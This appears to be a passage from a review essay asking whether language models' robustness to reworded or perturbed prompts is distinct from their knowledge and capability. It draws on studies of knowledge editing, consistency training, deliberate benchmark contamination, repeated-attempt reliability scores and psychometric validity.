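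A large change inside a model need not do much damage, which is another reason not to read too much into internal signals. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked six kinds of perturbation through GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. Replacing pieces of text at random changed the geometry of internal activity more in the GPT-2 models than in the Qwen models, but harmed the GPT-2 models' predictions less. The comparison is rough because the two families split text into different pieces. The study also did not test the models on facts.

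Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, compared two ways of locating the damage from typos and similar noise. One finds the layers, or processing stages, where the model's activity changes most. The other finds the layers where restoring the activity from the clean question brings back the original prediction. In the two models that passed the researchers' checks, the layers that changed most tended to be those where restoration helped least, with correlations of −0.72 to −0.88. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) also distinguishes the size of an internal change from its effect on the response. A weaker or altered signal inside a model is therefore poor evidence that the model can no longer use a fact.

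A model may also find the right fact but fail to give it in a format that the marking software accepts. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before further training and incorrectly afterwards. Of the new answers, 77.3% were in the wrong format or too wordy. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the answers, so the model still contained most of the facts.

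WikiProfile is less exposed to these problems because its questions contain no typos and another language model grades the answers by meaning. When a model fails to recall a fact on WikiProfile, failed retrieval is therefore a more plausible explanation than it is when accuracy drops under typos or padding.

### What does a failure show?

Some researchers treat any failure under a harmless change as proof that the model never had the knowledge. In *PertEval*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) counted a question towards a model's "real" knowledge only if the model answered it correctly both in its original form and after a combination of changes. These included paraphrasing the question, reordering the options, relabelling them and putting them before the question. GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.5% by this standard on four MMLU subjects. Li and colleagues reported that ordinary testing overestimated its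 knowledge by 25.8 points.

Most of the loss came from the model more often choosing a wrong option in addition to the right one, which it did in 21.7% of cases after the changes, up from 12%. Li and colleagues suggest that it had memorised the correct options without being able to rule out the others. But one of the changes required the model to judge each option separately, so it may have had trouble with the new format.

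Li and colleagues also assume part of what is in dispute. To check that their changes did not alter the knowledge a question requires, they collected questions that all their models answered correctly, and reasoned that a strong model should still answer them correctly after the changes. But GPT-4 Turbo scored 11 points lower on the history questions in this set when the options came first. Either this change affects the knowledge a question requires, which seems unlikely, or a model can meet the researchers' own standard for mastering a question and still fail a harmless variant of it.

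Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine the general form of this reasoning. They are philosophers and researchers writing about whether language models have minds, and they call it the "robustness strategy". It has three steps:

1. If a model has an ability, it should succeed on every task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails one of those tasks.
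3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the ability.

They compare the model to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would reasonably suspect that the student had memorised the answers.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such failures are evidence, but they argue that a failure counts against an ability only if nothing else explains it equally well. They borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a system can do in principle, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. For example, models have struggled to count the letters in "strawberry" because they receive the word in a few large pieces instead of separate letters, which is more a problem with their input than an inability to count.

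People also make mistakes when a question about a fact they know is changed slightly. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know that the story is about Noah. This mistake therefore doesn't show that they lack the knowledge.

The comparison with the arithmetic student fits facts less well. A student who has memorised sums lacks the method for solving new ones, but no method can work out where Oasis first played, so it has to be remembered. Answering from memory would defeat the purpose of an arithmetic test, but a model's ability to complete a Wikipedia passage from memory is good evidence that it has stored a fact.

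However, the competence defence needs independent evidence that the model has the ability, because otherwise any failure could be excused as a problem of performance. Tsuji and colleagues have such evidence, since their models gave the right word once the typo was gone. Calderon and colleagues have it for facts that a model can complete in context or recognise among four options. If a model fails in all these ways, the simplest explanation is that it doesn't have the fact.

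Even with good evidence, people can disagree about how much an ability includes. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem. One such disagreement is over whether having a fact means encoding it or knowing it, and further tests of a model would not settle it.

Whether a fact is missing or stored but not recalled matters to a developer. A missing fact calls for more training data or a document the model can consult, while a stored fact that the model fails to recall may only need more thinking or training that makes it easier to recall. The distinction makes no difference to someone who asks an ordinary question and gets the name of the wrong band.

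## Can training change robustness and knowledge separately?

Several kinds of training experiment are relevant to the causal reading, the claim that neither robustness nor knowledge can change without the other. Researchers have varied how training texts present facts, inserted single facts into already trained models, penalised inconsistent answers, and added test questions to the training data.

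### One wording or several

Invented facts are useful because researchers know exactly what a model has read about them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) made up 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. In the basic version, each person had one six-sentence biography, with the facts always in the same order. In other versions, each person had several biographies that gave the same facts in different words or with the sentences shuffled.

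The researchers trained small models from scratch on everyone's biographies. They then fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples, with questions and answers about half of the people. The test asked the same kinds of question about the other half. The facts, the model design and the training settings stayed the same, so only the presentation varied:

| Training text for each person | Correct answers about new people |
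|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same sentence order | 41% |
| One wording, five sentence orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, shuffled sentences | 96.6% |
| One biography, with questions about half the people mixed in from the start | 86.6% |

The models trained on single biographies had memorised the text. They correctly predicted the first piece of each attribute in a biography more than 99% of the time, but they could rarely answer questions about those attributes. A model more than five times larger still failed after seeing each person 1,350 times.

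To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each person's attributes. When the model was trained on one biography per person, the probes predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding sentences instead of to the person. When the model was trained on five shuffled biographies per person, the probes predicted all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them.

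In Calderon and colleagues' terms, the single-biography models encoded the facts but did not know them. If knowledge means encoding, this result is a clear counterexample to the causal reading, because recall changed greatly while the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly throughout. A defender of the strict claim could answer that the model had stored a paragraph and not a fact about a person, and the probes give this some support. The experiment also used one fixed question for each attribute, so it tested whether a model could recall a fact at all, not whether rewording the question would change the answer.

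The last row of the table shows that training can make facts accessible without varied biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare mixed training to studying for an exam, because the model first learned the answers to the practice questions and only later connected them with the biographies.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested models on reworded facts. They wrote 25 sentence templates for each attribute, used 20 in a given person's training biographies and kept the other five for testing. They define knowledge as information abstracted from the form it appeared in during training, so a memorised sentence doesn't count. Shuffling the sentences was again crucial, and the models also needed some variety in wording.

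The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each employer was, and then stopped improving for a while before they learned facts about individuals. During this plateau, they developed the attention patterns they needed for recall. Attention patterns determine how much a model draws on each earlier word. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

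Fine-tuning on new people, by contrast, made the models quickly lose much of what they had learned about the original people, but hardly changed their attention patterns. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the loss to damage in the layers that store associations, and they reproduced it in a toy network with no attention. A model therefore seems able to lose facts but keep the mechanism for finding them. This is evidence only about mechanisms, though, because the researchers did not measure whether the models' remaining correct answers became more or less consistent across wordings.

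### Writing a fact into a finished model

Knowledge editing changes a small part of a trained model's parameters so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. In one common example, researchers edit a model so that it gives the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux as English instead of French. The new answer is false, so the model is unlikely to have learned it before the edit.

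Researchers usually report two success rates, which *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) defines as follows:

efficacy score = share of edits after which P(new answer) > P(old answer) in the edited wording

paraphrase score = the same share when the question is a paraphrase

The gap between these scores indicates how much a new fact depends on its wording. However, both scores are lenient. Suppose that, given a paraphrase, the edited model assigns a probability of 12% to English, 10% to French and 30% to German. The edit counts as a success, although the model would most likely answer "German". For one of its benchmarks, *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) requires the new answer to be the model's first choice.

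Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, also required an exact match. They applied nine editing methods to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, making 2,000 edits for each of four sets of facts. Then they went further than paraphrasing and asked the model to judge whether the new fact was true or false. For Qwen2.5 and an editing method called MEMIT, the results were:

| Set of facts | Correct in the edited wording | Correct as true or false |
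|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 96.5% | 48.8% |
| Multi-CounterFact | 93.4% | 37.3% |
| MQuAKE | 69.9% | 14.9% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 58.0% | 13.6% |

Accuracy was lower on the true-or-false question than in the edited wording for 32 of the 36 combinations of method and fact set. In the other four, fewer than 40% of the edits had worked even in the edited wording. Many of the true-or-false results are below the 50% expected from guessing. The statements all appear to have been true according to the edit. If so, the models mostly answered "false". They may have kept the old fact, or they may tend to reject statements in this format.

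The researchers also gave the models negated prompts to complete, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". After MEMIT edits, Llama 3 gave the new answer to 69% of these prompts on Multi-CounterFact, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones. On Wiki-CounterFact, the same model gave the new answer to only 6% of negated prompts, so Liu and colleagues' claim that every method collapsed on all four sets is too strong.

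Neither test measures perturbation robustness exactly, since both change the correct answer, but they do show that success with one wording can be very shallow. Liu and colleagues suspect that editing creates a shortcut from the name "Darrieux" to the word "English" that bypasses their meaning. If they are right, the model never learned the fact from the edit, so its failures don't show that a model can know a fact well and still recall it inconsistently. People on both sides of the dispute could accept these results.

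### Penalising inconsistent answers

Consistency training aims at robustness directly. The model receives a question in its original and perturbed forms, and the training penalises it for treating them differently. In the version by Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, has three parts:

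loss = λ₁ × *L*(clean) + λ₂ × *L*(perturbed) + λ₃ × JS(*P*, *Q*)

The weights λ set how much each part counts. *L* is the cross-entropy, which for a single-word answer is −ln(probability of the correct answer). *P* and *Q* are the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers under the clean and perturbed prompts. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart they are. With *M* as the average of *P* and *Q*:

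JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*), where KL(*P*‖*M*) = sum over answers of *P* × ln(*P* ÷ *M*)

Suppose that there are two possible answers and all the weights are 1. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 90% under the clean prompt and 50% under the perturbed one. *M* is then 70% and 30%, the two KL terms are 0.116 and 0.087, and JS is half their sum, 0.10. The first row below shows this case, and the others show three ways in which the model could become perfectly consistent:

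| Probability of the correct answer, clean → perturbed | *L*(clean) | *L*(perturbed) | JS | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% → 50% | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 90% → 90% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 50% → 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 10% → 10% | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 | 4.61 |

The JS term alone would be equally low for any of the last three rows, including the one where the model is consistently wrong. The other two terms train the model toward answers that are both consistent and correct. But they also teach it the correct answers to perturbed questions, so an improvement under the full loss may come from learning the task better.

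Qiang and colleagues' own results suggest that this happened. They trained LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023, to recognise what users wanted from a voice assistant. They perturbed the requests with synonyms, paraphrases and words that sound alike, such as "give mi moore lite". The performance drop rates were:

| Training | Sound-alikes | Synonyms | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean requests only | 16.7% | 13.9% | 8.6% |
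| Clean requests and JS term | 15.7% | 12.1% | 7.8% |
| Clean and perturbed requests | 9.0% | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| All three terms | 8.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

The consistency penalty did little on its own but helped more when combined with correct answers for the perturbed requests, especially for paraphrases. A drop rate can also improve because accuracy on clean requests falls, and the main results don't include that accuracy after training.

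Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, do report it. They worked with Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large on three tasks: judging grammar, labelling film reviews, and deciding whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They searched for changes to the characters or words of the instruction that did as much damage as possible. One of their remedies trains the model so that its internal activity is similar for the clean and perturbed versions of a text. This training uses pairs of texts without any correct answers, and none of the pairs came from the three test datasets. Another remedy involves no training at all, because the model simply tries to repair the instruction before following it. Averaged over both kinds of perturbation, the results were:

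| Method | Performance drop rate | Accuracy with clean instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.6% | 80.1% |
| Training for similar internal activity | 8.3% | 79.8% |
| Repairing the instruction, no training | 7.0% | 80.0% |
| Repairing the instruction, with training | 5.1% | 79.1% |

These results are strong evidence that robustness can change while task performance on clean prompts stays almost the same. In the third row, the model's parameters don't change, so its stored knowledge doesn't change either. However, the tasks require very little factual knowledge, and a damaged instruction may prevent the model from identifying the task. The results therefore show that researchers can improve how a model interprets a prompt without improving its ability at the task.

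### Does trained consistency carry over to new tasks?

The improvement may not extend far beyond the tasks used in training. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four Llama and Qwen models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with tasks not seen in training. Each dataset had several templates, and the study compared ordinary fine-tuning on one template with training on many, and with two methods that add a consistency objective, including the one by Qiang and colleagues. They scored the outputs with Rouge-L, which measures overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

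Training on many templates helped the small models most when each training step used only one template. The score on the worst template rose from 0.21 to 0.36 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.31 to 0.45 for Qwen3 0.6B. Adding consistency objectives rarely helped further. On both Llama models, Qiang and colleagues' method gave the most consistent outputs on validation data from the training setting, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. Even after the best training, the gap between a model's best and worst templates was at least 40% of its performance.

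This partly supports Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' view. The models became more consistent mainly on the tasks they were trained on, whereas a general skill should carry over to new tasks. The largest models had only 8 billion parameters, though, and larger ones might generalise better.

One method included every template for an example in a single training step. This made scores on different templates more alike, mainly because the best scores fell.

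Sadrieh (2026) investigated this problem further in a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. During training, each template changes the model's parameters in a slightly different direction. For 57% of the parameters, at least two templates produced changes in opposite directions, and averaging them cancelled about a fifth of the total change. Sadrieh adapted two techniques that resolve such conflicts, roughly by keeping only the changes that agree with the majority direction. When training could adjust every parameter, this nearly halved the variance between templates on the same example, with little loss of average accuracy. The other training methods improved accuracy but did not reliably reduce this variance.

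These results are the most direct evidence against the causal reading for task performance, because different training methods changed accuracy and robustness separately within one study. The fall in variance also can't be an arithmetic result of a change in accuracy, since accuracy hardly changed. But most of the tests involved choosing a label or giving a short answer, so they provide little evidence about the recall of stored facts.

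Training can also make a small model more consistent without making it larger. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that training on paraphrased questions raised the consistency score of Llama 3.1 8B from 2.19 to 2.63, which is comparable with the scores of much larger models. This weakens the idea that robustness requires a large model, although the training may also have improved the model's accuracy.

### Leaking the test

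A benchmark is contaminated if a model has seen its questions during training. Contamination might produce correct answers that depend on the published wording, which would make a model look less robust than its real skill warrants. To measure this, Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, leaked test questions on purpose. They fine-tuned four small models on a mixture that included 100 GSM8K problems in their published wording, and kept another 100 problems out of the training as controls. They trained each model four times. The figures below are the gains on leaked problems minus any change on the controls, in percentage points:

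| Model | Leaked wording | Paraphrases not in training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 |

On average, about three quarters of the gain carried over to new wordings, with a 95% interval of 50% to 113%. The paraphrases kept the original numbers, so a model could have remembered the answer without learning how to solve the problem. OLMo's large gain also partly reflects protection from damage, because fine-tuning badly hurt its performance on the control problems in at least one run.

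Accuracy gained from leaked test questions can carry over to reworded versions, but how much depends on which parts are reworded. When Opoku and Banahene leaked ARC questions with their correct answers to StableLM, accuracy rose by 49 points on the original questions and 51 points on versions that reworded the question but kept the answer options. When they reworded the options too, the gain was 24 points.

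Consistent answers under paraphrase therefore do not prove skill, since a model may have memorised an answer that it can give to several wordings of the same question. Tests such as C-BOD, which look for a drop in score when questions are reworded, would miss most of this contamination. In the GSM8K experiment, only about 6 of the 25 points would show up as such a drop.

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) isolated the effect of stored information more strictly. Each of 2,048 programming tasks showed the model a code and four possible values, but only a private record revealed which value belonged to the code. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the records for a different half of the tasks, so every task could serve as its own control. Without the record, the models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. With it, accuracy rose by an average of 6.3 points on the exact task, 6.3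 points on a paraphrase and 4.1 points when the structure of the data or the programming interface also changed.

The models had learned these facts only weakly, yet on average paraphrasing did not reduce their performance. This is some evidence against the idea that models can recall only firmly stored facts when the wording changes, although gains and losses on individual tasks could have cancelled out. The models also learned the link between code and value directly from the leaked records, and every paraphrase still contained the code. This may be why more of the gain carried over than in the GSM8K experiment.

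Contamination can't explain all sensitivity to wording. Faghih and colleagues point out that models often fail a question as published but answer a paraphrase correctly, which is the opposite of what memorising the published wording should produce.

The benefit of leaked test data can also disappear and then partly return. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) put five copies of test sets into models' early training. On GSM8K, the accuracy of a contaminated Qwen2.5 1.5B model jumped, then fell back to the level of a clean model as training continued on other text. Later fine-tuning on the relevant kind of task brought back some of the advantage. The model had evidently kept some of the leaked information but lost the ability to use it, and fine-tuning restored that ability without showing the model the test again.

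### Is better access a new capability?

Someone who believes that robustness comes with mastery can accept most of these results and still deny that they separate robustness from capability, if they take capability to mean what a model can reliably do. On this view, training that helps a model recall facts it previously couldn't, as thinking before an answer sometimes does, makes the model more capable. Few people would say that Allen-Zhu and Li's models were equally capable when one scored 9.7% and the other 96.6%, even though both had memorised the same facts.

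The reply works well when training raises the number of correct answers. It has more trouble with Sadrieh's result, in which answers became steadier while average accuracy stayed about the same. Suppose a model answers two questions correctly in half of their wordings. Training could change this in two ways:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average accuracy | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
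| Before training | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 of 2 |
| Better access to both answers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2 of 2 |
| Steadier answers only | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1 of 2 |

Better access to stored knowledge should raise average accuracy, as in the second row. Sadrieh's result looks more like the last row, where the model gains one reliable answer but can no longer answer the other question, however it is worded. Whether the model's capability has grown depends on whether we count the questions it answers in every wording or those it answers in at least one.

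Defining capability as reliable success also makes it harder to justify skipping separate robustness tests. Agrawal and colleagues' models scored about 80% on clean instructions before and after training, although they had become much better at following damaged ones. If that improvement counts as capability, then accuracy on a single clean wording does not fully measure capability.

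## Does robustness arrive once a task is mastered?

If robustness comes with mastery, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue, models should become consistent as their accuracy on a task approaches 100%, even without training for consistency. Researchers can now check this because leading models score near the maximum on many benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues' results on MMLU are evidence against this, since inconsistency made up more than half of the variation in correctness. But MMLU contains many hard questions, so a fairer test would use questions simple enough that a capable model should never miss them.

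### Right once and right every time

Two scores separate what a model can do at its best from what it does every time. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* are right. If each attempt at an item has an independent probability *p* of being right:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ

If *p* is 90% and the model makes four attempts, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 66%. Pass@*k* suits tasks such as programming, where software can check several attempts and keep one that works. Pass^*k* matters more when nobody checks the answers.

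*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applies both scores to groups of related questions. Its benchmark, which Google released in November 2026, has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

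The researchers ran each question six times. The usual way to estimate pass^4 from six attempts is to calculate the share of the 15 possible groups of four that contain no error. A single wrong answer leaves five such groups, so the estimate for that question falls from 100% to 33%.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try but passed only 85.8% of the families on average. The table compares this with the limits that accuracy sets, from the formula given earlier, and with the result if errors were independent:

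| | Single try | Lowest possible share of families passed | If errors are independent | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model | 97.8% | 65% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Average of the five best | about 97% | 52% | 61% | 85.8% |

The leading models were therefore much more consistent than they would have been if their errors had been independent. This conclusion depends on how many correct answers a family requires. If a family required only four, independent errors at 97% accuracy would leave 89% of families fully correct, and the models' result would look slightly worse than that.

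Beating the 61% shows that errors cluster on particular questions, as they do on IMDB and BoolQ, but not that the models have any special resistance to change. At 97% accuracy, a model gives about one wrong answer for every two families. Since the five best models failed 14.2% of the families, each failed family contained an average of about 3.4 wrong answers out of 16, so the models were still right about four times in five. That could happen if a model made occasional mistakes on every variant, or if it always failed one variant and always passed the other three.

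The five models also differ more in the share of families they pass, from 80.5% to 92.4%, than in single-try accuracy. This is only weak evidence that robustness is a separate trait, because small differences in accuracy grow over 16 answers. If errors were independent, a model with 96% accuracy would pass 52% of families, and one with 98% accuracy would pass 72%.

Kelly and colleagues also report a Family Reliability Gap, a model's best-case score minus its consistent score, which ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across all 18 models. If, as Faisal describes it, the best-case score only requires a model to solve a family at least once, that score is easy to achieve and the gap reflects inability as well as inconsistency. A model with a 25% chance on every attempt would get at least one of the 16 answers right 99% of the time. A model that always fails the same variant and solves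 the others would also have a gap on that family, even though its result on each question never changes.

### Questions that had already beaten a model

Kelly and colleagues tested each candidate easy question four times on each of five models available in mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. They also required that a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person.

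This selection lowers the scores, so the results don't measure how often models fail easy questions in general. If, for example, only one candidate in five had made a model fail, and GPT-6.2 Astra never failed the other four or their variants, it would pass 98.5% of families built from all the candidates, instead of 92.4%.

However, the filter is less severe than it sounds. If every model had a 2% chance of error on a question, 20 attempts would still include at least one wrong answer about a third of the time. The leading models are also newer than the five used to select the questions. They may share some weaknesses with those five, but their own errors played no part in the selection.

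People slip on such questions too. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and the raters' average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%. Someone with a 90.8% chance of being right on each attempt would give 16 correct answers in a row only 21% of the time. Human errors probably cluster as well, which would raise that 21%. Such slips, like those on the question about Moses and the ark, don't show that people lack the ability.

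### What changes within a family

The variants change the wording, objects or layout of the original question, so some probably have a different correct answer. A model's answers can also vary randomly when a question is repeated. A model might therefore fail a family of variants because of new wording, new content or chance, and only the first concerns perturbation robustness.

Errors of visual perception account for 73% of wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounts for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image. If all the perception errors came from those questions, they produced at least about twice as many errors per question as those without images. Extra thinking helped much less with images than with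 text.

Someone who holds the mastery theory could reasonably reply that the models have not mastered vision. The exam is more informative about text, where the tasks include simple arithmetic, following symbolic rules and obeying constraints on the answer. Almost none of these tasks require a model to recall facts, so the results are little evidence of whether a model gives a firmly stored fact the same way every time.

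### The errors left in old benchmarks

Older benchmarks offer another check, because nobody selected their questions on the basis that recent models got them wrong. Scores on them often level off at 90–95%, and many researchers have assumed that the remaining errors come from faulty questions. If that were true, the models might already be perfectly reliable on these tasks.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They took questions from 15 older benchmarks, had several models answer them and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One GSM8K problem, for instance, begins with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty. Then they counted the errors that 24 models made on the cleaned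 sets. Three of the benchmarks show how much the results varied:

| Test | Questions left | Average errors before cleaning | Average errors after cleaning | Share of errors due to faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 273 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (harder word problems) | 274 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 195 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

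Faulty questions explained most of the errors on SVAMP but hardly any on Winograd. Every model still made at least one mistake on the cleaned GSM8K.

On the easiest tests, though, mistakes almost vanished. On SingleEq, a set of 100 very simple word problems, 22 of the 24 models made none. The mastery theory predicts this, but a perfect score on 100 questions is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model with a true error rate of 3% would still get one about 5% of the time. Vendrow and colleagues also used only one wording per question, so they measured how close models came to perfect accuracy, but not how much rewording the questions would lower it.

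More capable models are generally more reliable, but ability in one area does not guarantee reliability in another. OpenAI's o3-mini made at most two mistakes on each of the six mathematics tests, yet it missed 35 of 164 questions on one reading test, more than any other model tested.

Some of the remaining errors followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time, while other models had no trouble with the same kind of question. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes divided correctly, got a whole number and then rounded it up. In one problem, it worked out that a school trip needed 737 buses and answered 738. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

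The models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not make these particular mistakes. But the results show that a high average can hide a narrow type of question that a model usually fails. This is one way errors could cluster in Humanity's First Exam.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors on division problems about buses also expose a difficulty in the theory that robustness arrives once a task is mastered. The model may have mastered school arithmetic with a few lapses, or it may not have mastered division problems about buses. If every failure counts as proof that the model had not mastered that kind of question, no result could contradict the theory. To make it testable, researchers would have to define the task and the accuracy that counts as mastery before they measure robustness.

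Cleaning a benchmark matters for robustness scores as well as for accuracy. A model that understood an ambiguous question might still interpret it differently when the wording changed. Some of the 6–19% of IMDB reviews on which models gave inconsistent answers may be mixed reviews.

### The argument from perfect accuracy

One can also argue on purely logical grounds that robustness needs no measurement of its own. A model that is right 100% of the time can't vary in correctness. If models keep improving, they will approach this point, and any problem with robustness will disappear.

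Rabanser and colleagues consider this objection to their own work and compare it to an argument about fairness. A perfectly accurate classifier treats all groups equally well because it makes no errors for any of them. They accept the logic but call it "practically vacuous", because models are still far from perfect on realistic agent tasks and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

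Whether perfect accuracy implies robustness depends on which questions it covers. A model that is right under every wording and on every attempt is robust by definition. But a model that answers every question correctly in an ordinary benchmark's original wording may still fail when someone adds a typo.

Their reply goes too far in one respect, because accuracy begins to guarantee some consistency before it reaches 100%. If the accuracy covers all 16 answers in a family, a model with 99% accuracy must pass at least 84% of the families, and one with 99.9% must pass at least 98.4%. The same applies to one of their own scores, which they describe as independent of accuracy. From the repeated runs of each task, they calculate:

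outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. At an average accuracy of 97%, the score can't fall below 0.88, however the failures are distributed. At 60%, it could be as low as 0.04.

The accuracy a model needs depends on how many correct answers someone needs in a row. Rojas points out that small error rates can compound over a task with many steps. If errors are independent and can't be corrected, a model that is right 97% of the time at each step would fail more than half of all 23-step tasks. It would complete more of them if its errors clustered, but a developer can't tell from accuracy alone how strongly a model's errors cluster.

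The point about harder benchmarks is weaker. New benchmarks show that models have not mastered everything, but the mastery theory is about the older, easier tasks that people still use models for. Humanity's First Exam supports Rabanser and colleagues better, because it finds inconsistency on tasks where accuracy is already 96–98%. However, it also looked for questions that models fail. As long as researchers choose questions this way, new tests will keep finding failures even if such questions become rare in ordinary use.

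Rabanser and colleagues also found that over 24 months of releases, agents' accuracy rose considerably, while their overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. This is weak evidence against the idea that robustness follows capability, because robustness to paraphrased instructions makes up only a ninth of the overall reliability score. That score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and paraphrasing is one of three parts of the robustness score. The rest includes how much an agent's costs vary between runs and how well its stated confidence matches its results. The latest models did generally improve somewhat at handling paraphrased instructions.

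Their results by difficulty are more relevant. If models are least consistent in the stage between never solving a task and always solving it, outcome consistency should be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty. On GAIA, it instead typically rose or fell steadily from the easiest level to the hardest. Where it rose, the agents were probably failing the hardest tasks every time. Where it fell, as the mastery theory would predict, they may have been solving the hardest tasks only some of the time. GAIA has only three levels, and either pattern could appear if those levels covered only part of the range between tasks the agents never solve and tasks they always solve.

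## Should robustness have its own score, and how would it be measured?

Even if models become robust once they master a task, current models have not mastered many of the tasks people use them for, so testers still have to decide whether to report a robustness score alongside accuracy. Psychologists face the same decision when someone proposes a new test of personality or ability, and they usually want two kinds of evidence.

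A separate robustness score should have discriminant validity, meaning that it measures something different from existing scores. Two ways of measuring robustness should agree more closely with each other than either agrees with accuracy. The score should also have incremental validity, meaning that adding it to accuracy improves predictions of something people care about, such as failures in use.

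### Do different measures of robustness agree?

The discriminant test goes back to the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who in 1959 proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) draw three checks from their work in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Measurements of one trait should correlate strongly even when the methods differ. They should also correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits do. Measuring different traits by the same method should not make them look alike.

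*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes the same framework for evaluating language models in general. Nobody seems to have applied it to robustness, but the Brittlebench results allow a rough attempt. Romanou and colleagues measured accuracy drops under four groups of perturbation, which can serve as four methods of measuring robustness. The table below shows the rank correlations when their eight models are ranked by each drop and by accuracy. A positive number in the last column means that more accurate models tended to lose less accuracy.

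| | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word manipulation | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Padding | | 0.24 | −0.48 | 0.50 |
| Augmentation | | | −0.45 | 0.81 |
| Paraphrasing | | | | −0.24 |

The six correlations between robustness measures average 0.02, and the four correlations between those measures and accuracy average 0.35. Paraphrasing is the least informative group, because seven of the eight models lost 1.2 points or less. Without it, the averages rise to 0.22 and 0.55, respectively. General robustness fails the test on these figures, because its measures correlate more with accuracy than with each other.

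Eight models are too few to settle the matter. Only the 0.81 is large enough to be unlikely by chance. Noise also counts against robustness, because an accuracy drop is a small difference between two scores and is harder to measure than accuracy itself. The correlation we can expect to see between two scores is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

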